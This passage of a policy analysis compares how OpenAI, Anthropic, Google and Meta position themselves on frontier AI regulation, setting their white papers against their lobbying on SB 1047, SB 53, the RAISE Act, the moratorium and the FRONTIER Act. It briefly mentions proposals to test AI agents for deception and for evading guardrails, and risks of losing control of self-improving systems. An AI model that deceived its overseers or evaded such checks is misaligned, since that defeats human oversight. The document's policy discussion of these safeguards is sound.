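| Disclosure of training data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned: prefers rules on "outputs, not inputs" | Not mentioned: objects to "restrictions on training data" |
| Competition law | Not mentioned as a duty: seeks "legal certainty" for collaboration | Not mentioned as a duty: seeks "antitrust carve-outs" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
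| Limits on military use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Other publications partly address two of these omissions. In April, OpenAI proposed "clear legal and technical limits on how governments deploy AI". Those limits might apply to the armed forces, although OpenAI's list does not mention the military. The June blueprint does not include the proposal.

The larger change is at Google. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that the world will need safeguards to "maintain control of increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems", and proposed testing AI agents for deception and for attempts to get around their guardrails. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests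 proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also suggested that the testing body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

Google's official paper does not mention loss of control or blocking authority. Hassabis, the head of its laboratory, names both in his essay, but he signed it himself and posted it on his own newsletter, so a legislator could not be sure that Google's lobbyists would defend it. It is therefore fair to code both topics as "not mentioned" for the paper and "named" for Hassabis.

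### Damages, fines and the auditor's bill

OpenAI would preserve "accountability for severe harms", but Khan points out that its blueprint does not settle who could sue, how careful a developer must have been, or whether following the federal rules would count as a defense, all of which a court would need to know. She also objects to tying liability to the size of the harm. Courts usually look at conduct, such as whether the defendant was negligent, and a rule limited to severe harms could leave people with smaller losses unprotected.

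Anthropic rules out compliance as an automatic defense but does not propose a new right to sue. California's and New York's frontier laws do not give injured people that right either, because they leave enforcement of developers' safety duties to state officials. Anthropic's proposal therefore leaves out something that the Blumenthal-Hawley framework includes but the two state laws do not.

None of the companies mentions compulsory insurance. This does not count as an omission under the definition used here, because neither the state laws nor the AI Act requires insurance, and it is not among the FRONTIER Act's main duties. Insurance would still matter to victims, because a single catastrophe could cost more than $1 billion, and without insurance, victims who win in court can collect only what the defendant can pay. American law already requires operators of nuclear power plants to carry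 liability insurance for this reason.

New York's law and the FRONTIER Act both specify fines in dollars. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for makers of general-purpose models. Anthropic's formula resembles the AI Act's but leaves out the percentage, which determines whether the fine would matter to a large company.

Anthropic is also the only one of the four to suggest that evaluators not be paid directly by their clients, though evaluators paid from its common industry fund would still depend on the industry. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare arrangements like this with credit rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen and her coauthors would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools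 but keep the companies' money entirely out of deciding what counts as "safe".

They criticize Hassabis's proposed standards body because its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", and because he does not say whether it would have guaranteed access to models or how it would handle findings that need to be classified. They want companies to commit money and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after an unwelcome result. All three have worked on AI policy or security in or around government, and two held senior AI posts there, so their concern about classified findings deserves particular attention.

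### Competition law and military use

OpenAI and Anthropic do discuss competition law, but they want it relaxed. Competitors that share information risk breaking antitrust law, and both companies want legal protection for sharing it for safety purposes. Khan accepts that cybersecurity offers a precedent, since companies there can exchange technical signs of an attack. She argues that OpenAI's list of what companies could share goes well beyond that precedent by including "evaluation methodologies, incident learnings, and best practices". Companies could use the same channel to agree on when to release models, or on thresholds that are hard for newcomers to meet.

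Anthropic is more specific. It ties the antitrust carve-outs to intelligence about biological and other weapons, and asks for a separate safe harbor for exchanging cyber defenses and the ways users have found to bypass a model's safeguards. But neither company proposes a test for when cooperation on safety becomes collusion. Meta's silence on antitrust is odder, because Zuckerberg proposes to remedy concentrated power over AI by distributing the technology widely, with no role for antitrust enforcement.

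None of the four documents covers military use. Anthropic, at least, had not overlooked the military. The Miami Herald reports that the company sued the Pentagon on 9 March 2026 after being labeled a national security threat, and Anthropic published its framework three months later. The frontier safety laws and the AI Act do not regulate military use either, so its absence is an omission only when the documents are compared with something like OpenAI's own April list.

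### Preemption before measurement

In her paper for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, Khan's main conclusion about OpenAI is that its blueprint specifies preemption far more fully than measurement methods, thresholds or the organizations that would assess models. The text supports her. OpenAI describes when federal law should displace state law, which state laws it should displace, and which subjects states should keep, such as youth protection and environmental policy. CAISI would develop the methods for measuring loss of control or self-improvement later, together with developers. The blueprint leaves the thresholds blank, and most of the certified assessors do not exist.

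The contrast is a little weaker than it seems, because preemption is easy to enact but not especially well specified. Federal law would displace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", a phrase that Khan herself expects to cause years of litigation.

OpenAI's answer to Khan's objection is in its blueprint, which offers "guiding principles for institutional design", expects others to refine the details, and would preempt the states only when a comprehensive federal framework is "in place". If that means when the president signs it, the states could lose their laws years before CAISI can test anything. If it means when the tests work, Khan's objection mostly disappears. OpenAI could have clarified this in one more sentence, but it does not say which meaning it intends.

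Khan also objects that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although its proposed rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the idea. She points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. But this gap is easier to fill than the missing measurements, because a drafter could copy SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic already borrows that definition, and OpenAI wants the state laws to serve as the foundation for federal law.

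The lack of assessors is partly a choice. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest than a new private industry. She estimates from the House draft that CAISI would get roughly $100 million a year, and thinks it would lack experts more than computing power. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension if it runs out of time, instead of automatically permitting release as OpenAI proposes.

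ARI goes further and argues that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This is largely true of OpenAI's and Google's plans, which mainly call for checking whether a company follows its own framework. But the claim is too broad, because Anthropic's blocking options and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers both address whether safeguards are good enough. ARI (2026) then proposed in August that each developer's framework be held to minimum federal standards.

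### Google's two kinds of harm

A company can also leave something out by deciding what counts as an AI problem. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) argues that Google does this by sorting harms into two groups. The plan puts cyberattacks and weapons under frontier AI, which would get a new regulator. It puts almost everything else under "widely-deployed AI", for which Google mostly wants to apply or amend existing law.

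He objects that existing law depends on identifying a particular act, a victim and someone responsible, while many of AI's effects build up slowly across several companies. A local newspaper might lose readers because chatbots summarize its reporting, even if none of them copies an article closely enough to infringe its copyright. Software might influence a worker's hiring, shifts and dismissal without any single decision that she could challenge in court. Website owners can tell Google not to train on their pages, but a freelance journalist, without the lawyers and engineers a large publisher has, may never learn that her work was in the training data.

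Google's paper proposes more on everyday AI than this account suggests. It supports federal rules that would stop chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence in children, require chatbots to respond to signs of self-harm, and require image and video generators to mark their output. It also calls for human oversight of important employment decisions and describes payments and partnerships for some publishers. Some of these proposals would need new law. Gondwe's argument is stronger for the losses that Google would leave to voluntary deals, because a publisher can't enforce a partnership that Google hasn't offered.

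Gondwe would give the new regulator a board with a public-interest majority and legally required funding under independent management, and would limit staff moves between it and the companies. He also wants summaries of audits published, with exceptions for security and trade secrets. These summaries would answer Google's stated reason for confidentiality quite well, because they could show that a company had failed to follow its framework without revealing how to hack its systems.

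Khan makes a similar criticism of OpenAI. She argues that by defining safety as protection from catastrophe, the company leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, the harms that prompt most AI regulation and account for most of its day-to-day cost to businesses. She calls the choice both defensible and convenient. However, a second OpenAI document covers some of the omitted topics.

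### OpenAI's industrial policy paper

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* in April 2026, with ideas ranging from a public investment fund to audits of frontier models. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) treats it as marketing in the form of policy. His best evidence is a comparison with SB 1047, a bill OpenAI opposed. The bill included third-party audits, incident reports, safety protocols before deployment, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. OpenAI's paper proposed "auditing regimes", "incident reporting" and wider access to AI, but in much more general language.

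He also finds that some ideas have no obvious role for government. One, which he calls a product pitch, would help workers start businesses by using AI to handle their overhead. Another would give the public a say in how companies design AI systems, which OpenAI could start doing without a law.

Salvaggio concedes that OpenAI may have objected to a state regulating frontier AI, or to the details of SB 1047, more than to the bill's aims. The June blueprint gives that reading some support because it replaced "auditing regimes" with a yearly compliance audit and separate technical assessments, and added protection for whistleblowers. So part of his criticism was out of date within two months. OpenAI did not restore SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm, which it reduced to a single principle.

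Other early readers were similarly divided. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a* (2026) quotes one critic who accepted the ideas but saw a gap "between naming the solutions and building real mechanisms". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called the paper "a real improvement" on OpenAI's earlier documents and welcomed its suggestions on audits and incidents, but also pointed to the company's lobbying. OpenAI called the ideas exploratory, which is a fair defense of 20 proposals published to start a discussion. The same defense would be weak for the June blueprint, because OpenAI offered it as a framework for federal law.

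### Innocent explanations

A document about catastrophic risk doesn't need to cover everything that AI affects. This explains why Anthropic's framework doesn't address copyright or training data, and why Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* expressly leaves child safety and consumer protection to the states. It could also explain the omissions in OpenAI's blueprint. It doesn't explain those in Google's paper, which devotes a whole section to copyright but doesn't propose that developers disclose their training data, or in Meta's manifesto, which covers subjects from school tutoring to nuclear power. Nor does a focus on catastrophic risk explain why a proposal leaves out compensation for the victims of a catastrophe.

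Companies may also leave details to legislators, who have the authority to decide them. That is a good reason not to name a fine. A developer would invite ridicule by proposing $1 million and upset its shareholders by proposing 10% of revenue. Because OpenAI relies on the state laws, Congress also has some penalties to start from.

But the companies did not leave all the details to legislators. OpenAI specified what a developer could do if CAISI missed its deadline. Google listed three protections for companies under audit but no penalty for failing the audit. Anthropic set deadlines for its own industry, which shows that such a document can be detailed. Deference to Congress only partly explains the difference when a company is precise about its protections and vague about its duties.

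The best explanation for the missing right to sue is that injured people can already bring claims in state courts. For OpenAI, this explanation holds only if federal preemption leaves those claims intact, which the blueprint does not guarantee. Google relies on the principle that anything illegal without AI is illegal with it. That is reasonable for fraud or discrimination, but apart from the new frontier AI laws, which a federal framework might replace, no existing law requires a developer to keep control of an AI system that it uses only internally.

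None of the three explanations accounts for several omissions. OpenAI would let developers choose who audits them each year, but it sets no rule on who pays the auditors and doesn't require their findings to be published. Anthropic addressed both points eight days later. Meta asks for government cooperation on catastrophic risks but proposes no consequence for companies that refuse. Google's plan for frontier AI omits internal models and loss of control. Yet loss of control is a catastrophic risk by most definitions, the Code of Practice that Google signed already covers it, and the head of Google's own laboratory raised it in public less than three weeks after the paper appeared.

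## How the companies acted on real bills

Companies have to take more definite positions on bills than in white papers. A bill has fixed wording and a vote ahead, so a company that wants to remove an audit requirement has to ask a legislator to delete it. White papers carry no such pressure. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* observed that AI companies can propose sweeping ideas, knowing little will come of them, and still claim they warned Washington.

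A company also risks little by praising a bill that is sure to fail, and it can gain goodwill by endorsing one that is sure to pass, which it would have to obey anyway. A position is most informative when the outcome is uncertain and the company might influence it, so the table separates support given before legislators passed a measure from support given afterwards. It also separates requests for amendments from outright opposition, although a company can use requests for amendments to oppose a bill.

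| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Asked for amendments | No position found | Asked for amendments | Asked for amendments |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support before passage | Opposed unless amended | Opposed |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Supported preemption | Opposed | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it |
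| RAISE Act, 2025 | Support after passage | Criticized it, then support after passage | Opposed through trade groups | Opposed through trade groups |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused to sign |
| SB 53, 2025 | Asked for a way around it, then support after passage | Support before passage | Trade group opposed it unless amended | Support after passage |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Praised the earlier draft; no position found on the bill | Circulated its own draft | No position found | No position found |

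Where the table lists "No position found," the company may still have lobbied in private. The table omits Microsoft, whose clearest statements were about the moratorium.

### OpenAI's requests in Europe

In September 2022, two months before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act. Time magazine obtained the paper through freedom-of-information requests and reported on it in June 2023. The draft law reserved its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 did not belong in that category merely because a customer could use it for something risky.

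By the time the paper became public, Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models, and he was calling for regulation in capitals around the world. The paper predates his testimony by eight months, and a company could consistently want licenses for future models and lighter rules for GPT-3, even if the contrast looks bad for OpenAI. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its comments and that the draft had changed a great deal since.

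*Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) dates OpenAI's lobbying to 2023 and describes an effort to exempt models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use. This company-by-company record comes from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favors strict rules. If the date is right, the private requests and the public calls overlapped.

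Google also argued that Europe should regulate the applications built on general-purpose models instead of the models themselves. Meta opposed strict duties for such models and wanted exemptions for open-source systems, which anyone can download and modify. All three companies' requests would have shifted duties from developers toward the businesses that use their models.

The Code of Practice gave the companies a different choice, because by July 2025 the AI Act was already law and its duties for general-purpose models were about to apply to every large developer, whether it signed the Code or not. The decisions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sign are therefore weaker evidence of their views than Meta's refusal is of its views. Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

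### SB 1047 and the power to act before harm

SB 1047 was a harder test because nobody could be sure what Governor Gavin Newsom would do until he vetoed it in September 2024. OpenAI opposed the bill. According to the Future of Life Institute, it argued that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. Google registered its position as "oppose unless amended" and warned that state oversight would fragment regulation. Meta registered only "concerns" but lobbied against the bill, objecting in particular to risk assessments before release. Musk, whose company would have had to comply, supported the bill.

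OpenAI and Google have since changed their positions and now propose yearly outside audits and incident reports, though as part of a federal law. Meta has changed less, and in its 2026 manifesto it still rejects government review before release.

Anthropic's registered position was "support if amended". In a July 2024 letter, it asked legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models. It also asked them to stop the state from penalizing a developer for poor precautions before any catastrophe had occurred, arguing that safety research was too young for the government to prescribe the right methods. Legislators adopted much of what it asked for in August.

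Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this and still found some provisions concerning or ambiguous. The letter was more a favorable assessment than an endorsement, but it had some value to the bill's supporters because at the time OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted the bill stopped or changed.

The amendments matter more than the lukewarm letter. In 2024 Anthropic wanted the state to punish anyone only after harm had occurred. Its June 2026 framework would allow fines, and possibly a block on a developer's next model, even if nobody had been hurt. This nearly reverses the company's position on early enforcement. The change is consistent with its stated reason in 2024, that the science was immature, because that argument gets weaker as the science improves and the models become more dangerous.

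### The moratorium

Anthropic differed from its competitors more clearly on the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws than it had on any safety bill. The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Companies mostly left the lobbying to trade associations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. But Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, warned on the company's behalf of 50 states enacting "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security".

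PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* recounts a June Financial Times report, citing unnamed sources, that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to keep the ten-year ban on state AI rules. OpenAI's public position was less direct. PYMNTS's *Coalition Asks US House to Reject Freeze on State AI Regulations* describes a congressional hearing at which Altman asked for "light-touch" regulation, and he and Microsoft's Brad Smith urged Congress to deal with conflicting state rules. Wanting one national standard does not necessarily mean supporting the ban, which contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

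Anthropic objected to the moratorium mainly because it offered no federal alternative to the state laws it would have stopped. Amodei later gave this reason, and wrote that the company had long preferred a uniform federal approach. The Future of Life Institute sees a change in Anthropic's position, noting that Amodei defended the states' authority during the moratorium fight and that a few months later the company said the federal government was best placed to handle frontier safety. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants states to keep their powers only until Congress acts, which is roughly what its 2026 framework proposes.

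The Senate's 99–1 vote is almost no evidence of who had wanted the moratorium, because by then it was lost and senators had every reason to join the winning side. What the companies did in May and June, and afterward, is better evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that by 21 August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing another campaign against state rules. They presumably cared about the proposal, since they returned to it weeks after such a defeat.

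Meta and Microsoft also let Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, name them as supporters of his AI framework. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes both companies and also covers his SANDBOX Act, a bill to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list. Microsoft's listing is more recent than its 2023 licensing plan and, unlike that plan, is evidence that the company favors lighter regulation.

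### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while the Senate was still considering the moratorium. Meta opposed the bill through several groups, including Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. An industry group with ties to Google complained that it was too broad and could conflict with federal policy.

Anthropic took no official position, but its co-founder and policy chief, Jack Clark, publicly criticized the bill. He thought it was too broad and worried that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations would endanger smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, replied that he had written it to exclude small companies. Clark's concern about small firms was weak, since the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. His point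 about the fines was stronger, because the bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut that maximum to $1 million. Anthropic and OpenAI then welcomed it. In a July 2026 article, OpenAI's Lehane praised New York for showing that other states could adopt California's approach, which was also a hint that they should not write stricter laws. He also warned against "policy creep" in the article.

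### Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53

California's second attempt, SB 53, was much milder than SB 1047 from the start, and it became milder still. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists what legislators had changed since the committee last approved the bill, in order "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, they had:

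- removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- made risk assessments of internally used models confidential, with summaries going only to the state's emergency office;
- taken contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

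The analysis does not attribute any of these changes to a particular company. It lists the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents, and TechNet, which represents Google among others, as opposed unless legislators amended the bill further. It notes that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. TechNet had argued that disclosure could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. Google's 2026 paper gives the same two reasons for keeping audit reports confidential, so its policy proposal matches TechNet's lobbying on this subject.

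Anthropic is the only frontier developer the analysis names as a supporter. Anthropic (2025) announced its endorsement on 8 September, three days after the date of the amended text. It said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and still preferred federal rules, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Amodei later stressed that the bill spared smaller companies, as Clark had wanted New York to do.

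Anthropic waited until the bill had lost its audits and most of its maximum fine before endorsing it, but the endorsement might still have mattered. Both houses had to pass the bill by that Friday, KQED reported, and they were likely to, since the state senate had approved an earlier version by 37 votes to 0. Newsom's signature was less certain because he had vetoed the previous bill. An endorsement from a leading California developer could help him argue that the industry could accept this one.

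The remaining duties were light. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that a developer could drop a safety commitment just by publishing a new policy. Anthropic already had a public safety framework, so the law mostly required it to keep publishing one. By endorsing the law, Anthropic did give up the option to stop publishing if competition made that attractive.

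State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, was delighted. He said it could be hard to tell where AI companies would come down on safety, but "Never Anthropic". That was generous, because Anthropic had asked him to weaken SB 1047 a year earlier and its policy chief had attacked the New York bill in June. Still, the company's positions were somewhat consistent. It favored disclosure, opposed heavy penalties and wanted small companies exempt, and the final SB 53 fit those preferences better than SB 1047 or the first version of the RAISE Act.

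Anthropic's 2026 framework would restore several measures California had cut, including outside evaluation, protection for contractors and public reporting on risky internal models. The company may have wanted these in 2025 but accepted less to get a law signed, or it may have come to want them later.

### OpenAI's change on SB 53

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom asking California to "harmonize" with federal and global rules instead of adding its own, arguing that a patchwork "could slow innovation without improving safety". The letter did not name SB 53, and the Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI as having no public stance on the bill.

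SB 53 was the main frontier safety bill before the California legislature at the time of OpenAI's letter. The letter proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant with its requirements if the developer had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both. Although the proposal was formally a request for an amendment, it is fair to call it opposition because it would have left OpenAI with few new duties under state law.

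OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for. The analysis for the September hearing includes a clause that would let developers follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, if those rules meet certain conditions and the state's emergency office designates them. The bill does not include the wider exemption.

Ten months after the letter, OpenAI's blueprint named SB 53, along with the New York and Illinois laws, as a foundation for federal law. In July 2026 Lehane credited California with having "established the core disclosure framework". Meta also changed its position after the legislature had acted. It did so faster than OpenAI but with less enthusiasm, calling SB 53 a step in the right direction that left room for improvement.

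The cuts to SB 53 were probably not the main reason for OpenAI's change. Legislators made the last large cuts after OpenAI sent its letter, and a company may reasonably prefer the narrower text. But OpenAI proposes yearly audits in its blueprint, one of the requirements legislators had removed, and it would be unlikely to propose adding to the bill's demands if those had been its main problem.

OpenAI's wish for a single national rule explains more of the change in its position. In 2025 it wanted California to defer to federal arrangements that were mostly voluntary. In 2026 it wanted Congress to copy the states' laws and then displace them. Either way, the company would have one set of rules to follow. In between, California and New York enacted laws on frontier AI and the Illinois legislature passed one, which made a national standard without real duties much harder to get.

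Opinions about the technology had also changed. The blueprint reports early signs that AI is speeding up its own development, and Lehane wrote that recent weeks had shown the need for a coherent system as models became more capable. This would explain OpenAI's interest in testing and audits, but it explains less well the company's support for preemption, which began before those signs appeared.

thezvi, who liked the blueprint, pointed to a danger in building on these laws. The state bills were already weak compromises, he wrote, and Congress might water them down again, so OpenAI's opening offer could turn out to be its best. The test will come if a committee starts to remove the audits or the incident reports and OpenAI has to decide whether it still wants the law.

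### The FRONTIER Act

No frontier developer has had to face that test on the FRONTIER Act. Lehane commented on the larger House draft on 15 July 2026, eight days before its sponsors introduced the narrower bill. He called the draft "a productive step forward" and many of its provisions "thoughtful and worthy of support", but did not specify which ones.

The draft would have preempted California's law on disclosing training data, according to Trahan's office, as the Washington Examiner reported. It would also have imposed audits that NetChoice, an industry group, called aggressive and a risk to trade secrets. A developer could like either provision and dislike the other, and still use Lehane's words.

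The sponsors then narrowed the preemption and tightened the auditing. Within a week of the bill's introduction, Rep. Lori Trahan's office had collected praise in *What They're Saying* from people at nine organizations, most of them research or advocacy groups. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but said it would be hard to pass. No frontier developer appears on the list. TechNet welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" but did not endorse the bill or any of its provisions.

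The companies' absence from a sponsor's press release is weak evidence, since they may not have been asked or may have been negotiating in private. Their absence is still a little surprising, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had been asking for a uniform national standard for more than a year. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as such a standard, one that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill was unlikely to pass soon, so the companies would have risked little by supporting it publicly. The most likely deterrents are the licensed verifiers and the power to suspend models, because a company that endorsed them in July would find it awkward to oppose them in a later bill.

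Anthropic, which supports both outside evaluation and blocking power in principle, had the least reason to hesitate. It is also willing to take sides on pending federal legislation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic left a large trade association that was trying to keep three chip-export bills out of the annual defense bill. Anthropic also circulated its own draft frontier safety bill on Capitol Hill. Politico published the text in October, critics called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the bill's preemption clause, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

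For most of 2026, the companies could call for federal regulation with little prospect of getting it. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's September warnings met political intransigence in Washington. The November elections may have changed that. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. It adds that the Democrats' plans for AI legislation were still unclear and that some incoming committee leaders were resisting a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. If the sponsors reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in January and a committee takes it up, a company's endorsement of the bill or its request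 to delete the verifiers will carry more weight than anything the companies said about it in 2026.

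## Anthropic's published framework compared with its draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson confirmed the draft and told Politico that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", the policy document Anthropic had published in June.

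Comparing Anthropic's framework with its own draft bill is more direct than looking at a company's record on other people's bills. Companies mostly lobby on texts that someone else wrote, often through trade associations, so a reader has to guess how much of a position is the company's own. Most of the important clauses in one Anthropic document have a counterpart in the other. The main complication is that the framework sometimes gives legislators several options, while a bill has to pick one. A bill that picks the mildest option is consistent with the framework, though it shows what Anthropic would settle for, while a bill that offers less than that departs from the framework.

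In the table, "narrower" means the draft covers less than the framework or gives officials and evaluators less power, and "broader" means the reverse. For preemption, "broader" means federal law would displace more state law.

| Clause | June framework | Draft bill | Draft compared with framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm", or any of three procedural failures | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Narrower | Imminent risk of harm on the same scale |
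| Who may block it | An agency, either directly or through a court | A federal court in Washington, DC, at the Commerce Department's request | Narrower | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Other officials' power to halt models | No limit proposed | Barred | Missing from the framework | Barred on the same grounds |
| Covered risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | Only the first three can justify a block | Narrower | A short list, including biological weapons and loss of control |
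| Agency rulemaking | Yearly review of who is covered, with wider rulemaking possible | No power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Missing from the draft | Standards for verifiers |
| Evaluator licensing | Published standards, and perhaps licenses | Registration and self-certification | Narrower | License required for verifiers |
| Evaluator assignment | Random in high-stakes cases, as an option | Developer chooses | Missing from the draft | Developer hires |
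| Evaluator payment | Common industry fund, as an option | Developer may pay if the fee does not depend on the result | Narrower | Yearly federal review of auditors' independence |
| Evaluator's warning to government | Public review, with no deadline for a warning | Within 72 hours of an assessment that finds an imminent risk | Broader | Verifier reports at least every six months |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 15 days | Same | Within 72 hours |
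| Preemption | Only under a law as strong as the framework | Disclosure, evaluation, incident reports and state power to suspend models | Broader | Disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| Liability | State injury claims survive, and compliance is no defense | State common law on liability survives | Same for common-law claims | Ordinary state law survives, but verifiers get immunity |

### Blocking a dangerous model

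Much of the news coverage focused on the size of the catastrophe, as in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). But the figures are the least distinctive part of the draft, since they come from California's SB 53 and also appear in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had already recommended SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in a footnote to the framework. In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an analysis for the Chinese technology site Huxiu, 陈 (2026) objects that no publicly known AI accident would have reached the threshold. This suggests how high the threshold is, but the clause is about what a model could do, so a model could meet it before causing any accident.

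Adding the word "imminent" changes the proposal more than the new figures do. In the framework, an imminent catastrophe justified emergency measures, such as a temporary ban that would lapse unless a court upheld it. In other cases, a model could be blocked if the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluator found a significant risk. The draft allows a block only when the risk is imminent. A model that might help someone build a biological weapon in two years could pose a significant risk without posing an imminent one. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power has the same limit, but under that bill licensed verifiers would also judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, well before a catastrophe was close.

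According to Politico, the draft allows a block only for an imminent risk, so it omits the framework's three procedural grounds, such as a skipped evaluation or an unqualified evaluator. Those grounds would have been the easiest to prove, because showing that a company did not publish a report doesn't require predicting a catastrophe.

The draft differs most from the FRONTIER Act in its procedure. The Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a suspension, but *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) explains that the draft would leave the decision to a judge in Washington, DC. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the relevant clauses. The Commerce Department would have to argue in detail that the model was dangerous, separately from anything an evaluator had found, and the court would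 rule "without deference" to either the department or the evaluator.

On this point, the draft bill is weaker than every option in the framework. Even under the framework's most restrained option, an evaluator's finding of significant risk was a violation that the agency could take to court. Under the draft, a significant risk would not be enough. Even if an evaluator warned the Commerce Department of an imminent one, the department would have to prove the danger from scratch.

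The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The Commerce Department would surely raise that harm, since it would be the basis of its petition. But because the bill lists only the harms of blocking the model, the developer's lawyers would have an extra argument to make.

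Stanciuc reported that under Anthropic's draft, no other agency or official could suspend a model. According to 陈, this ban covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release, but applies only to officials acting unilaterally. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause that binds even the President, but in exchange it gives the Secretary of Commerce a quick way to act. Anthropic's draft would leave a lawsuit as the only option.

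The framework's fourth risk, automated AI research, cannot by itself justify a block under the draft. The omission is odd because Amodei argued in September that AI's role in its own development had made the June framework insufficient. However, Hashim says the draft handles automated research and containment failures better than the FRONTIER Act does, and that it has good rules on company security.

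### Who would check the developers

To stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators, the framework suggested licenses, public ratings, random assignment and shared funding. The draft bill instead has evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, and it lets the developer pay them as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

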